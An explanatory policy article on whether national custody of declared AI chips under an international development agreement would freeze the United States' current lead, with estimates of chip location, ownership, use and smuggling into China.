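# Would national custody of declared AI compute lock in today's distribution of chips?

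## What is national custody of declared AI compute, and what might it freeze?

National custody of declared AI compute is a way to enforce limits on AI development. Each state tells an international body where its large collections of AI chips are and lets foreign inspectors in, but the chips stay on its territory and under its law. Several proposals for halting or slowing the most dangerous kinds of AI work rely on some version of it, though no government has adopted one. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

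Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. If a rule for policing AI development leaves every chip where it is, it might also turn the lead the country happens to have at signing into a lasting one.

### Chips that inspectors can count

AI chips are processors that perform a very large number of calculations at the same time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* explains that they are far better than ordinary processors for training and running AI models because most of the arithmetic involved can be done in parallel. AI compute is the computing capacity of these chips. Some writers also use "compute" for the number of operations the chips perform, which is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Proposals for a training limit use this unit to cap the calculations that may go into one model.

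A handful of chips is far too few to train a frontier AI model. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week for a training run of 10²² FLOP and two years for one of 10²⁴. These estimates come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). About thirty models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. A run of that size would take twenty years on the same sixteen chips, and a developer would need roughly 1,300 chips working together to finish it in three months.

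Chips that share a training run also need to be close together, or at least have very fast links, because they constantly exchange results and a slow connection leaves them waiting. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog post defending chip controls, estimates that the largest successful training run on scattered hardware has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. This obstacle may shrink. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect better methods to let distant data centers act as one, which is one reason they would have inspectors track the chips more than the buildings.

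Chips are easier to track than most inputs to AI, such as algorithms and data, because they are physical objects that very few companies can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks: Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. An inspectorate could track new chips from the factory onwards, but it would have to rely on declarations and investigation to find chips already in use. Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

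It is hard to say how much compute would escape national custody. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising one of the proposals, put about 99% of AI-relevant compute in large data centers that a state could declare. But the public data are much less complete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that outside researchers have traced about 78% of frontier AI chips to a corporate owner and have identified the buildings that house 15% of them, in a search that covered only large sites. Governments with legal powers and intelligence services would do better, though nobody has yet tried this at such a scale.

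Counting also needs a common unit, since chips differ in power. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ because the measure uses specifications on paper. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents.

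That total is a stock, the chips already installed. The flow is the new capacity that arrives in a given period, and for AI chips it is so large that it soon exceeds the existing stock. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's AI compute even if no chip ever wore out. If the stock doubles every year, for example, three quarters of it is always less than two years old. An agreement that fixed the ownership of only today's chips would therefore have little lasting effect on who holds compute, but one that governed new chips could determine almost all of the distribution.

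### Declaring, consolidating and inspecting

Proposals often run three steps together that do quite different things.

To declare its AI chips, a state reports their locations, types and numbers, and keeps the register up to date. A declared facility is a data center that a state has reported and opened to inspection. If the agreement attaches consequences to the numbers, it also needs a baseline date for counting holdings. The choice of date matters more than it would for tanks or warships because chip holdings change so quickly. A state that is adding chips quickly would prefer a late date, and a state whose lead is shrinking would prefer an early one.

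Consolidating means gathering chips from many small sites into a few large ones, so that inspectors have fewer places to visit. A company whose chips move to another building can still own them and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already use remote machines. Scher and Thiergart stress that verification depends on where the chips are, and that who owns or uses them is largely a separate matter. But they also point out that verification gets easier still when fewer countries have large amounts of compute, because fewer governments then have to cooperate. Consolidation within a country doesn't change the international distribution of chips, but consolidation between countries would, probably in favor of those that already have the most.

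Inspectors can check that the declared chips are present by examining a random sample and leaving cameras to confirm that none are removed. They can also check what the chips are doing, but this is harder because the owner will want to keep its models and data secret. In both cases the chips stay where they are, whether the inspectors leave or stay on as observers.

None of the three steps by itself sends a chip to another country or gives anyone else control of it. Under national custody, the state that hosts a declared facility keeps physical and legal control of it, and others only inspect. The idea appears in Plan A, a proposed US–China deal that AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends. As Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan, home governments would still regulate their own AI companies, and all the parties could check on one another.

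National custody can be incomplete. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's chips would eventually carry software that lets either the US or the Chinese government halt their work at any time. This would give a foreign government a veto over the chips, well beyond a right to inspect them. But that government still couldn't run anything on the chips, so it would gain no compute.

### How custody could lock in a lead

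Suppose that two rival states sign an agreement, and inspectors count the chips each holds on the baseline date. One has several times as many as the other. Each may keep the chips on its territory, but the agreement limits further changes, perhaps by capping the production of new chips or by requiring approval before anyone installs or transfers them. The trailing state would ordinarily have had to build faster than the leader to close the gap, and it has now given up the right to do so. The leader has given up the same right but had less need of it. The leader on the baseline date therefore stays ahead for as long as the agreement lasts.

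The freeze could last a long time, since Scher and colleagues have in mind a halt of potentially decades, and Plan A would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The leader's advantage on the baseline date could also be very large. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, estimates that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025. It calls that lead fragile, which if anything strengthens the complaint, because a trailing state that expected to catch up would give up more than one with no hope of doing so.

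How much this complaint matters depends on how important chips are to AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper that favors treating AI chips like enriched uranium, argues that they are the main ingredient. It cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. This probably overstates the effect of chips alone, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Even so, a government that read such figures would hesitate to accept being held permanently to a seventh of its rival's capacity.

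*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises a similar objection to its own proposal, a chip agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It concedes that the agreement may be criticized, like the treaty, for creating an unfair divide between states that may possess a dangerous capability and states that may not. The two objections are only partly similar, because the nuclear treaty gives its two classes of members different rights. A custody rule could give every state the same rights and still leave them very unequal, since they start with different amounts of compute.

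The weak point in the argument is the clause about restricting change. Custody determines who keeps existing chips, but a lead becomes permanent only if another part of the agreement stops the trailing state from adding more.

### Four things an agreement could freeze

"Freeze" can refer to absolute quantities, shares of the total, growth rates, or the ability to build advanced AI. The examples below apply different rules to a world of two countries, where A has 70 units of AI compute and B has 10. B starts with 12.5% of the total, and the gap between the two countries is 60 units.

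| What happens after the baseline date | A | B | B's share | Gap in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither adds capacity | 70 | 10 | 12.5% | 60 |
| Both double | 140 | 20 | 12.5% | 120 |
| Each adds 20 units | 90 | 30 | 25% | 60 |
| A grows 50% a year and B 100%, after two years | 157.5 | 40 | 20% | 117.5 |
| The same, after seven years | 1,196 | 1,280 | 52% | B leads by 84 |

The lock-in argument is strongest in the simplest case, a freeze on absolute quantities. With no net additions, A keeps its 70 units, its share and its lead. Even then, the agreement has to specify a unit. If the unit is chips, A can replace 70 H100s with 70 TPUv7s and have 161 H100-equivalents without breaking the agreement.

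Each country's share can stay frozen however much total compute grows. If both countries double their compute, B still has an eighth of the total, but the gap grows from 60 units to 120. Whether B is worse off depends on what the units are for. If B cares about its relative weight in the world economy, nothing has changed. If some dangerous project takes 100 spare units, A can now run it but B still cannot. If each country instead adds 20 units to its starting amount, the gap stays at 60 and B's share doubles.

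Freezing growth rates could preserve the shares or change them, depending on the rule. A common ceiling, say 50% a year, preserves the shares if both countries grow at the limit, and B can gain on A only in years when A falls short of it. If an agreement instead holds each country to its previous growth rate, a faster-growing follower eventually overtakes the leader. In the example, B passes A in the seventh year. The gap in units widens for the first five years, so a negotiator who looked only at units would think B was losing ground even though its share was rising throughout.

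Compute and the ability to build advanced AI can each grow while the other stays fixed. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause in which neither side advances its AI but the installed stock of compute keeps doubling every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but the time a follower would need to reach the paused leader's level by secretly breaking the pause falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and don't measure any actual country, but the mechanism requires only that extra chips speed up research.

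In the opposite case, chip holdings stay fixed while methods improve. The number of operations needed to train a model to a given level has been falling about threefold a year, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. At that pace, B's 10 units could do after two years what took 90 units on the baseline date, which is more than A had then. A's 70 units would have improved by the same factor, so A would still be ahead, but B would have passed the capability level that made A worrying in the first place. A also can't easily keep better methods to itself. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says that algorithmic secrets leak so readily that a big gap between the United States and China is hard to sustain. It adds that finding new methods itself takes compute, which favors whoever has more of it.

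A training limit could narrow A's lead even if the distribution of chips stayed the same. If no one may train a model above a certain size, and B's 10 units are enough to reach it, B can lawfully train as large a model as A can. A could still use its other 60 units to serve more customers and run more copies of existing models. They would also matter in a breakout, an attempt to build a prohibited system before others can stop it. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US technological lead among the drawbacks of their draft, even though it would leave large American data centers in place and in private hands.

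## Where are the world's AI chips today?

About 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In an older census of data centers, the United States had about 75% and China about 15%. Both sources count chips by physical location, which determines which country would take custody of them. Shares by owner or user would differ, since Chinese companies rent chips abroad and American companies own data centers in many countries.

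Nobody has a full register of AI chips, so these figures rest on indirect evidence, customs records in one case and public announcements in the other. They agree on who is ahead, but less closely on how much China and the rest of the world have.

### Following the chips out of Taiwan

Epoch AI introduced its chip imports data on October 27, 2026 and updated them in November. The method relies on TSMC's position in the market. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that TSMC has a near-monopoly on advanced chips and that most of its factories are in Taiwan. Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, also happens almost entirely in Taiwan, according to 何's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), a Taiwanese press report on the data. A chip bound for a data center outside Taiwan therefore has to cross at least one border, which creates a customs record. Huawei's chips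 come from a separate manufacturing chain in China, so Epoch AI adds an estimate of domestic production to the customs figures.

Many chips pass through another country before they reach the one where they are used. A factory in Mexico may build a Taiwanese chip into a server and ship the server to Texas. In Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*, economists at the bank Banamex put Taiwan's share of US server imports at 36% in the first half of 2026 and Mexico's at 34.5%, with Mexico ahead in the second quarter. Counting chips only where they first arrive would greatly overstate the size of Mexico's AI industry, and adding up both shipments would count the same chips twice. Routes also change quickly. China supplied 60% of US computer equipment imports in 2017 and 2% in the first half of 2026.

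Customs records usually give the value of a broad class of goods, such as servers, so researchers have to estimate how many chips of each model the money bought. This probably causes more error for small importers than for the United States, where mistakes on individual shipments are more likely to average out.

Nvidia's accounts would be a worse guide to where chips are. *26 November 2026* (seldon.report, 2026) summarises a Financial Times story that puts the company's 2025 revenue through its Singapore subsidiary at $104 billion. If chips were located wherever Nvidia booked the sale, Singapore would be one of the world's largest hosts. But the customs data leave only 18% for all countries other than the United States and China, so most of the chips sold through Singapore must have gone to other countries.

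Even a correct customs figure can include chips that aren't running. Epoch AI notes in its sales data that data centers may need more time to bring delivered chips online. The delay can be long if a government causes it. In early November 2026, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports to the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 has more memory than an H100 but performs the same number of operations per second, so the stockpile equals about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Hong Kong is Chinese territory but has its own customs border, so an agreement with a baseline date would have to specify whether these chips count toward China's total.

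The 72% figure is cumulative since 2022, and the distribution of new chips may be more lopsided. 何 reports that the United States took 78% of the capacity added in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. At that pace, the newest six months of chips make up about 37% of everything installed. If the United States took 78% of those chips and now has 72% of the total, its share must have been around 69% at the end of 2025, so it would have risen by about three points in half a year.

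The 78% deserves more caution than the 72%, which Epoch AI gives in its own summary. 何's article wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington. It also cites an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the United States had about 75% of frontier AI compute at the end of 2025. That estimate can't measure the same thing as the other two figures, because a country that held 75% and then took 78% of the new chips would now have more than 75%, not 72%. The earlier figure may refer to ownership, or to a narrower set of chips.

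The same article puts China's share at 18% of chips but 10% of capacity, and attributes the gap to export controls and China's reliance on weaker chips. If both figures are right, the average AI chip in China has about half the capacity of the average chip elsewhere. A negotiator could therefore make China's holdings look nearly twice as large by proposing to count chips. China might even prefer that unit, since a cap on the number of chips would leave it more room to gain by replacing weak chips with strong ones.

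### Counting known data centers

Before the customs data appeared, the usual source on where AI chips were located was *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a census of large AI data centers by Pilz and colleagues. They gathered public information on about 500 systems built between 2019 and early 2025, estimated the performance of each, and added up the results by country. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China about 15%. The United Kingdom, Germany and Japan, all important in traditional supercomputing, had marginal shares.

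The census covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. This is a severe limit, because the systems in it are the ones that somebody chose to publicize or failed to keep secret. If it covers 15%, the American systems in it make up about 11% of world capacity. The census doesn't show where the other 85% is, so it is compatible with almost any American share of the world total. The 75% American share in the census is a good estimate of the world share only if the hidden data centers are spread across countries in much the same way as the known ones.

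This may not hold for China. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's cluster data through July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because coverage is limited and information about China's computing infrastructure is hard to get. But American companies don't announce everything they build either. If the census misses a larger share of American capacity than of Chinese capacity, then 15% is too high for China, even though the Chinese systems it lists are all real and it omits many others.

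The customs data do not have this problem, since a chip leaves a trade record whether or not its owner announces it. They also include chips in data centers too small for a census of leading systems. That may be why the rest of the world's share is 18% in the customs data but only about 10% in the census.

The two sources also cover different dates, which could explain most of the disagreement about China. If the installed stock doubles every nine months, almost 70% of the compute in place by mid-2026 arrived after the census ended in March 2025. China's share could really have fallen from 15% to 10% over those fifteen months if it received about 8% of the new capacity. The United States tightened its export rules in April 2025, so such a fall is plausible. But the census is too incomplete to show how much of the difference is real change and how much comes from missing data centers.

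Policy papers also cite a round figure of 75% for the United States. IFP, a Washington think tank, used it in March 2026 when arguing against selling H200s to China. These repeated citations add little evidence, since they may all draw on the same few datasets. The agreement between the census and the customs data is stronger evidence because the census counts buildings while the customs data track shipments.

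### The other 18%

Sales figures provide a rough check on this remainder. Epoch AI reports that around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to projects that governments outside the United States support or facilitate, though companies own most of these projects. Nvidia accounts for about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so the projects would make up about 10% of new compute. Ordinary commercial data centers abroad could account for the rest of the 18%.

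Splitting the 18% between countries is much harder. If researchers assign shipments containing 1% of world compute to the wrong country, the American share moves from 72% to 71% or 73%, which is too small a change to affect anyone's conclusions. The same mistake could double or halve the figure for a country with 1% or 2%. An agreement that gave rights or duties to smaller hosts would need better numbers than one between the United States and China.

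Malaysia's AI chips are among the better documented, largely because investigators have looked for smuggled chips there. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia later found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. If the chips Nvidia found were the same mix of models as the missing ones, they alone made up a little under 1% of the world's AI compute.

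Southeast Asia may now fall behind in hosting AI chips. In November 2026 Nvidia told Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply with new US export rules, according to the Financial Times story in seldon.report. The rules target Chinese companies that use American chips through cloud providers, but they also reduce the number of chips these four countries host, whoever the customer is.

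In early 2025, the census found little compute in Europe and Japan relative to the size of their economies, but much of today's stock did not exist then. Most public information about the Gulf states and India covers what governments and companies intend to build, which is a poor guide to what they have.

Many countries have almost no AI chips. An Oxford study that TIME reported on found that GPUs, the kind of processor that includes Nvidia's AI chips, were highly concentrated in only 30 countries. The study is older than the others and used a different method, and some countries have opened data centers since. Even so, most of the world's nearly 200 states would probably have no large facility to declare.

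### Planned sites in the rankings

Some popular rankings are very different. Voronoi (2025), a data graphics site, credits the United States with 39.6 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates with more than 23 million and Saudi Arabia with over 7 million. By these figures, the Emirates would have more than half as much AI compute as the United States, and China would not be in the top three.

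The ranking can't describe chips that existed in 2025, because these three countries alone would have had more than four times the 15 million or so H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026. Voronoi also gives the Emirates about 188,000 chips, so each would have to do the work of more than 120 H100s. A B200, one of Nvidia's best chips at the time, does the work of about two and a half. Even 188,000 B200s would amount to only 470,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% of Epoch AI's world total.

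Electricity demand also suggests that the ranking's figure for the Emirates is too high. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's 15 million H100 equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts. At the same rate, the 23 million attributed to the Emirates would need over 15 gigawatts. The ranking most likely counts planned campuses as if they were finished and full of future chips.

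The Federal Reserve charts planned clusters separately from finished ones. If a planned cluster is smaller than roughly 100,000 H100s and has no announced completion date, it is counted in the total for 2030. The chart of plans leaves out China because too little is known about Chinese projects. A ranking that mixes plans with finished sites therefore exaggerates capacity and also favors countries where developers announce projects early, before they have the chips or the power, over countries where developers say little.

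This matters for a baseline date because governments would have a reason to argue that their unfinished sites should count. A Gulf state might have most of its expected compute in contracts and half-built data centers when inspectors arrive. If the rule counted only installed chips, that state would enter the agreement as a minor host.

### How many chips have smugglers brought into China?

The largest known gap in the location data is chips smuggled into China in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the median, about a third of AI compute in China would be smuggled.

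Epoch AI estimated this in two ways. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach someone in China, so researchers can look for chips missing outside China or on sale inside it. For each estimate, Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input many thousands of times to produce a range of possible totals.

The estimate of missing chips starts from allegations in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of the total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, and Bloomberg's reporting suggests that some 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips are unaccounted for. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. In the Supermicro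 indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

Epoch AI then lowers the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived. It also raises the total to account for undiscovered smuggling, assuming that public cases cover about a quarter of all smuggling. That share is the weakest number in the calculation. It is based on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% possible. The resulting median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

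The estimate from inside China multiplies the number of black-market vendors by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, based on reporting by journalists who looked for them, each selling mostly between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is 700,000 chips, with a wider range than the estimate from missing chips.

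The final estimate of 660,000 is a weighted average of the two simulations. Averaging gives a narrower range than either simulation has alone, but it assumes that their errors are independent. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the published range, because some of the same cases and chips appear in both simulations and both depend on what journalists happened to find.

Other estimates are close, though they are not independent either. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 working paper by Grunewald and Fist for the think tank CNAS, estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025 and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years combined. Epoch AI modeled its vendor calculation on the CNAS one. Its total is higher than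 ChinaTalk's partly because it assumes smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell series.

Trade statistics also suggest smuggling on the scale of the public allegations, without relying on any of them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, as Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smugglers have good reason to mislead Malaysian customs but less reason to mislead Chinese customs, because selling the chips is legal in China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, and at black-market prices perhaps half as many. The mismatch could also have innocent causes, such as servers that only passed through Malaysia.

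Investigators at C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, used six months of government records and counted only chips that appear explicitly in trade data and other documents. They say their findings almost certainly understate the true volume. The count helps check whether diversion happens, but it can't lower the upper end of the range much.

Epoch AI's comparisons allow a rough calculation of how much smuggling could raise China's share of the world's AI chips. The alleged smuggling cases total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had imported legally or made itself by the end of 2025, so that legal stock was about 1.2 million. The median smuggling estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock, which puts the world total at around 22 million. China would then have had about 5% of that total with no smuggled chips, 7% at the low end of the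 smuggling estimate, 8% at the median and 13% at the high end.

The customs figure of 10% falls inside that range. It probably includes some smuggled chips, since Chinese customs evidently record part of the contraband. Adding all 660,000 to it would therefore count some chips twice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, by contrast, leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese total, though Epoch doubts that smuggling adds up to the millions of chips China would need to come much closer to the big American cloud companies.

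Smuggling estimates cover only chips that physically entered China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) gives a higher figure, almost half of China's AI compute, but that figure also includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Those chips are in other countries, which would have custody of them.

### Which findings hold up

| Estimate | What it measures | United States | China | Main weakness |
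|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, chip imports | Capacity added since 2022, from customs records and Chinese production | 72% | about 10% | Chips pass through third countries; some may be idle |
| Same data, as reported by 何 | Capacity added in the first half of 2026 | 78% | not given | Press report with errors |
| Same data, as reported by 何 | Number of chips | not given | about 18% | Treats weak and strong chips alike |
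| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Known large systems, to March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% | Covers 10 to 20% of capacity |
| Calculation from Epoch AI's smuggling figures | Legal, domestic and smuggled capacity in China, end of 2025 | not given | 8% (7 to 13%) | Most smuggling goes undetected |

The United States would still have most of the world's AI chips if every correction were made in China's favor. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is 1.6 million. If the customs data missed all of them, all were wrongly counted as American, and the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong were also added to China's total, China would have about 20% of the stock at the end of 2025 and the United States about 65%, more than three times as much. The central estimates put the ratio at about seven to one.

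China's second place also looks secure, since no credible count of installed chips puts any other country near it. It is unclear whether China has more chips than all the remaining countries combined, because it does in the census but not in the customs data. The evidence that the American share is still rising is weaker than the evidence for its size, because it depends on a single press report about six months of shipments.

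## Whose share counts when host, owner and user are in different countries?

National custody gives each chip to the country where it is located, but the benefits go largely to the chip's owner, who collects the rent, and its user, who gets the computing. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Those chips have about as much computing power as 37,500 H100s. They would count toward China's share if negotiators assigned chips by user, but not by host or owner.

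### Who owns the chips?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world's total, mostly in chips it designed itself. Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any of the biggest American owners, and their share had been falling.

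The 71% covers different chips from the 72% that are in the United States, so it doesn't confirm that figure. The five companies own data centers in many countries, and the 71% leaves out other American owners. One of these, SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in its two Memphis data centers at the end of 2025, nearly 3% of the world total. American companies therefore own at least about 74%, not counting CoreWeave and the other smaller cloud companies.

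China's share is 5% by ownership and 10% by location. The gap is largely due to smuggled chips, which the ownership figure leaves out. Including them would raise that figure to about 8%.

Epoch AI starts from chip makers' sales and divides them among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It assigns ownership informally. If a technology company and outside investors own a data center jointly, Epoch AI may credit all of it to the technology company, and it always credits rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. The data don't show where each owner's chips are, so a negotiator can't use them to count the American-owned chips in other countries.

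### Who runs work on them?

A list of chip owners would leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the most important AI developers, because cloud companies owned virtually all the chips they used at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at that time and Anthropic to about 1.2 million. By comparison, Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceX's AI lab 600,000.

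OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the large ones. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending gives nearly the same number. The Anthropic figure rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. Google DeepMind's could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between its own lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

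Together the five developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working stock at the time at roughly 16 million, so more than half went to other uses. Some of the rest ran smaller developers' models, and some ran the systems that select which posts and advertisements people see on social media.

The user isn't always obvious. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models on chips that Microsoft runs itself. Epoch AI leaves these chips out of OpenAI's total, partly because OpenAI doesn't pay for them. It also notes that a developer may be unable to move such chips to research. An agreement to limit dangerous AI development could define the user as whoever can switch a chip from serving customers to training a new model.

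Epoch AI's data on users cover only American developers so far. The main source for a comparison with China is the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Its *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026) puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute use near 8 to 1. The ratio between the five largest developers on each side is near 10 to 1, though the gap is narrower for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, because it rents compute overseas. If the national ratio is right, Chinese users have at most 11% of the world's AI compute, since the two countries' combined share is nine times China's.

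IFP estimated earlier, in October, that Chinese AI companies got about 24% of their compute by remote access to data centers abroad and about 22% from smuggled chips (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*, a Korean press report). IFP expected the rented compute to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later if nothing stopped it. Rentals would then have supplied over 40% of the growth in Chinese compute.

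### A ledger of 100 chips

An invented example shows how much the three counts can differ. Suppose three countries have 100 identical chips between them. Country A is home to large cloud companies. Country B has many AI developers but few chips, so its developers rent abroad. Country C has cheap power and many data centers, most of which serve foreigners.

| Chips | Host | Owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
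| 30 | A | A | A |
| 15 | B | B | B |
| 10 | C | A | A |
| 15 | C | A | B |
| 20 | C | C | B |
| 10 | C | C | C |

Each country leads on one of the counts:

| Count | A | B | C | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By host | 30 | 15 | 55 | C |
| By owner | 55 | 15 | 30 | A |
| By user | 40 | 50 | 10 | B |

National custody gives C control of 55 chips. If C honors every contract, nobody loses computing on the first day, but C's government can now stop the work on the 45 chips that foreigners use. If C keeps all its chips for its own people, its use rises from 10 chips to 55, while A's falls from 40 to 30 and B's from 50 to 15.

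C might also expel only B's developers, perhaps under pressure from A. B's use would again fall to 15 chips, and 35 chips would need new users. A owns 15 of those 35 and could take them over, which would bring its use to 55. In all of these cases, A keeps the 30 chips at home and B keeps its 15, so only the chips in C change hands.

The real distribution is much less balanced. The United States leads China about 7 to 1 by host, about 8 to 1 by user and at least 14 to 1 by owner, though the lead by owner falls to about 9 to 1 if smuggled chips count as Chinese. These estimates come from different researchers and dates, so the differences between 7, 8 and 9 mean little. The choice of count therefore hardly changes the comparison between the two big powers, but it matters much more for countries like C, which may host a lot of compute that they neither own nor use.

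### American chips on foreign soil

A strict territorial rule would give host states control over American-owned chips in their countries. Host states already have some authority over these chips, because international law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory. But it also lets a state regulate its own companies abroad, under the nationality principle. The United States and Malaysia can therefore both make demands of an American company that runs a data center in Malaysia. If those demands conflict, the outcome depends on each government's enforcement power, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the two countries. A territorial custody rule would put Malaysia's demands first, at least on the questions that the custody agreement covers.

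Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often the two kinds of authority overlap. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries, found 775 outside the United States, and recorded the nationality of each operator, meaning the company that runs the site or provides its cloud services. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56%. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the value overall and almost none of the value of AI projects, though the data on China are limited.

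From this, Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim legal authority over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They take the 54% that an industry survey places on American soil and add 48% of the other 46%. But the 54% describes large data centers in general, and AI chips are more concentrated. By the customs figures, the United States has 72% at home and could claim authority over about half of the 18% in neither the United States nor China, for a total of about 81%.

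The United States would hand over roughly the nine percentage points between 72% and 81%, which is almost as much AI compute as all of China has. The real amount could be larger, because Richardson and colleagues found no operator for 36% of the value in their sample, and American companies ran about three quarters of the rest. It could also be smaller, because the sample ends in 2024, includes sites that were only planned, and measures investment rather than chips. Either way, the countries that gained would mostly be American partners.

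American policy researchers already worry about how much power these hosts have. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) covers commercial projects, such as those the United States agreed with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, not arms control. It warns that a host government may have the legal power to make a company disclose data or change how it operates. Even close allies have laws and intelligence services that don't always serve American interests.

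Brookings is also concerned that if much of American AI development came to rely on data centers abroad, host states could use them as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and moving elsewhere would be slow and expensive. It compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips, though it doubts that data centers will ever be as concentrated. National custody would strengthen the host's position further, because a government that wanted to interrupt an American company's work could claim that the agreement required it to.

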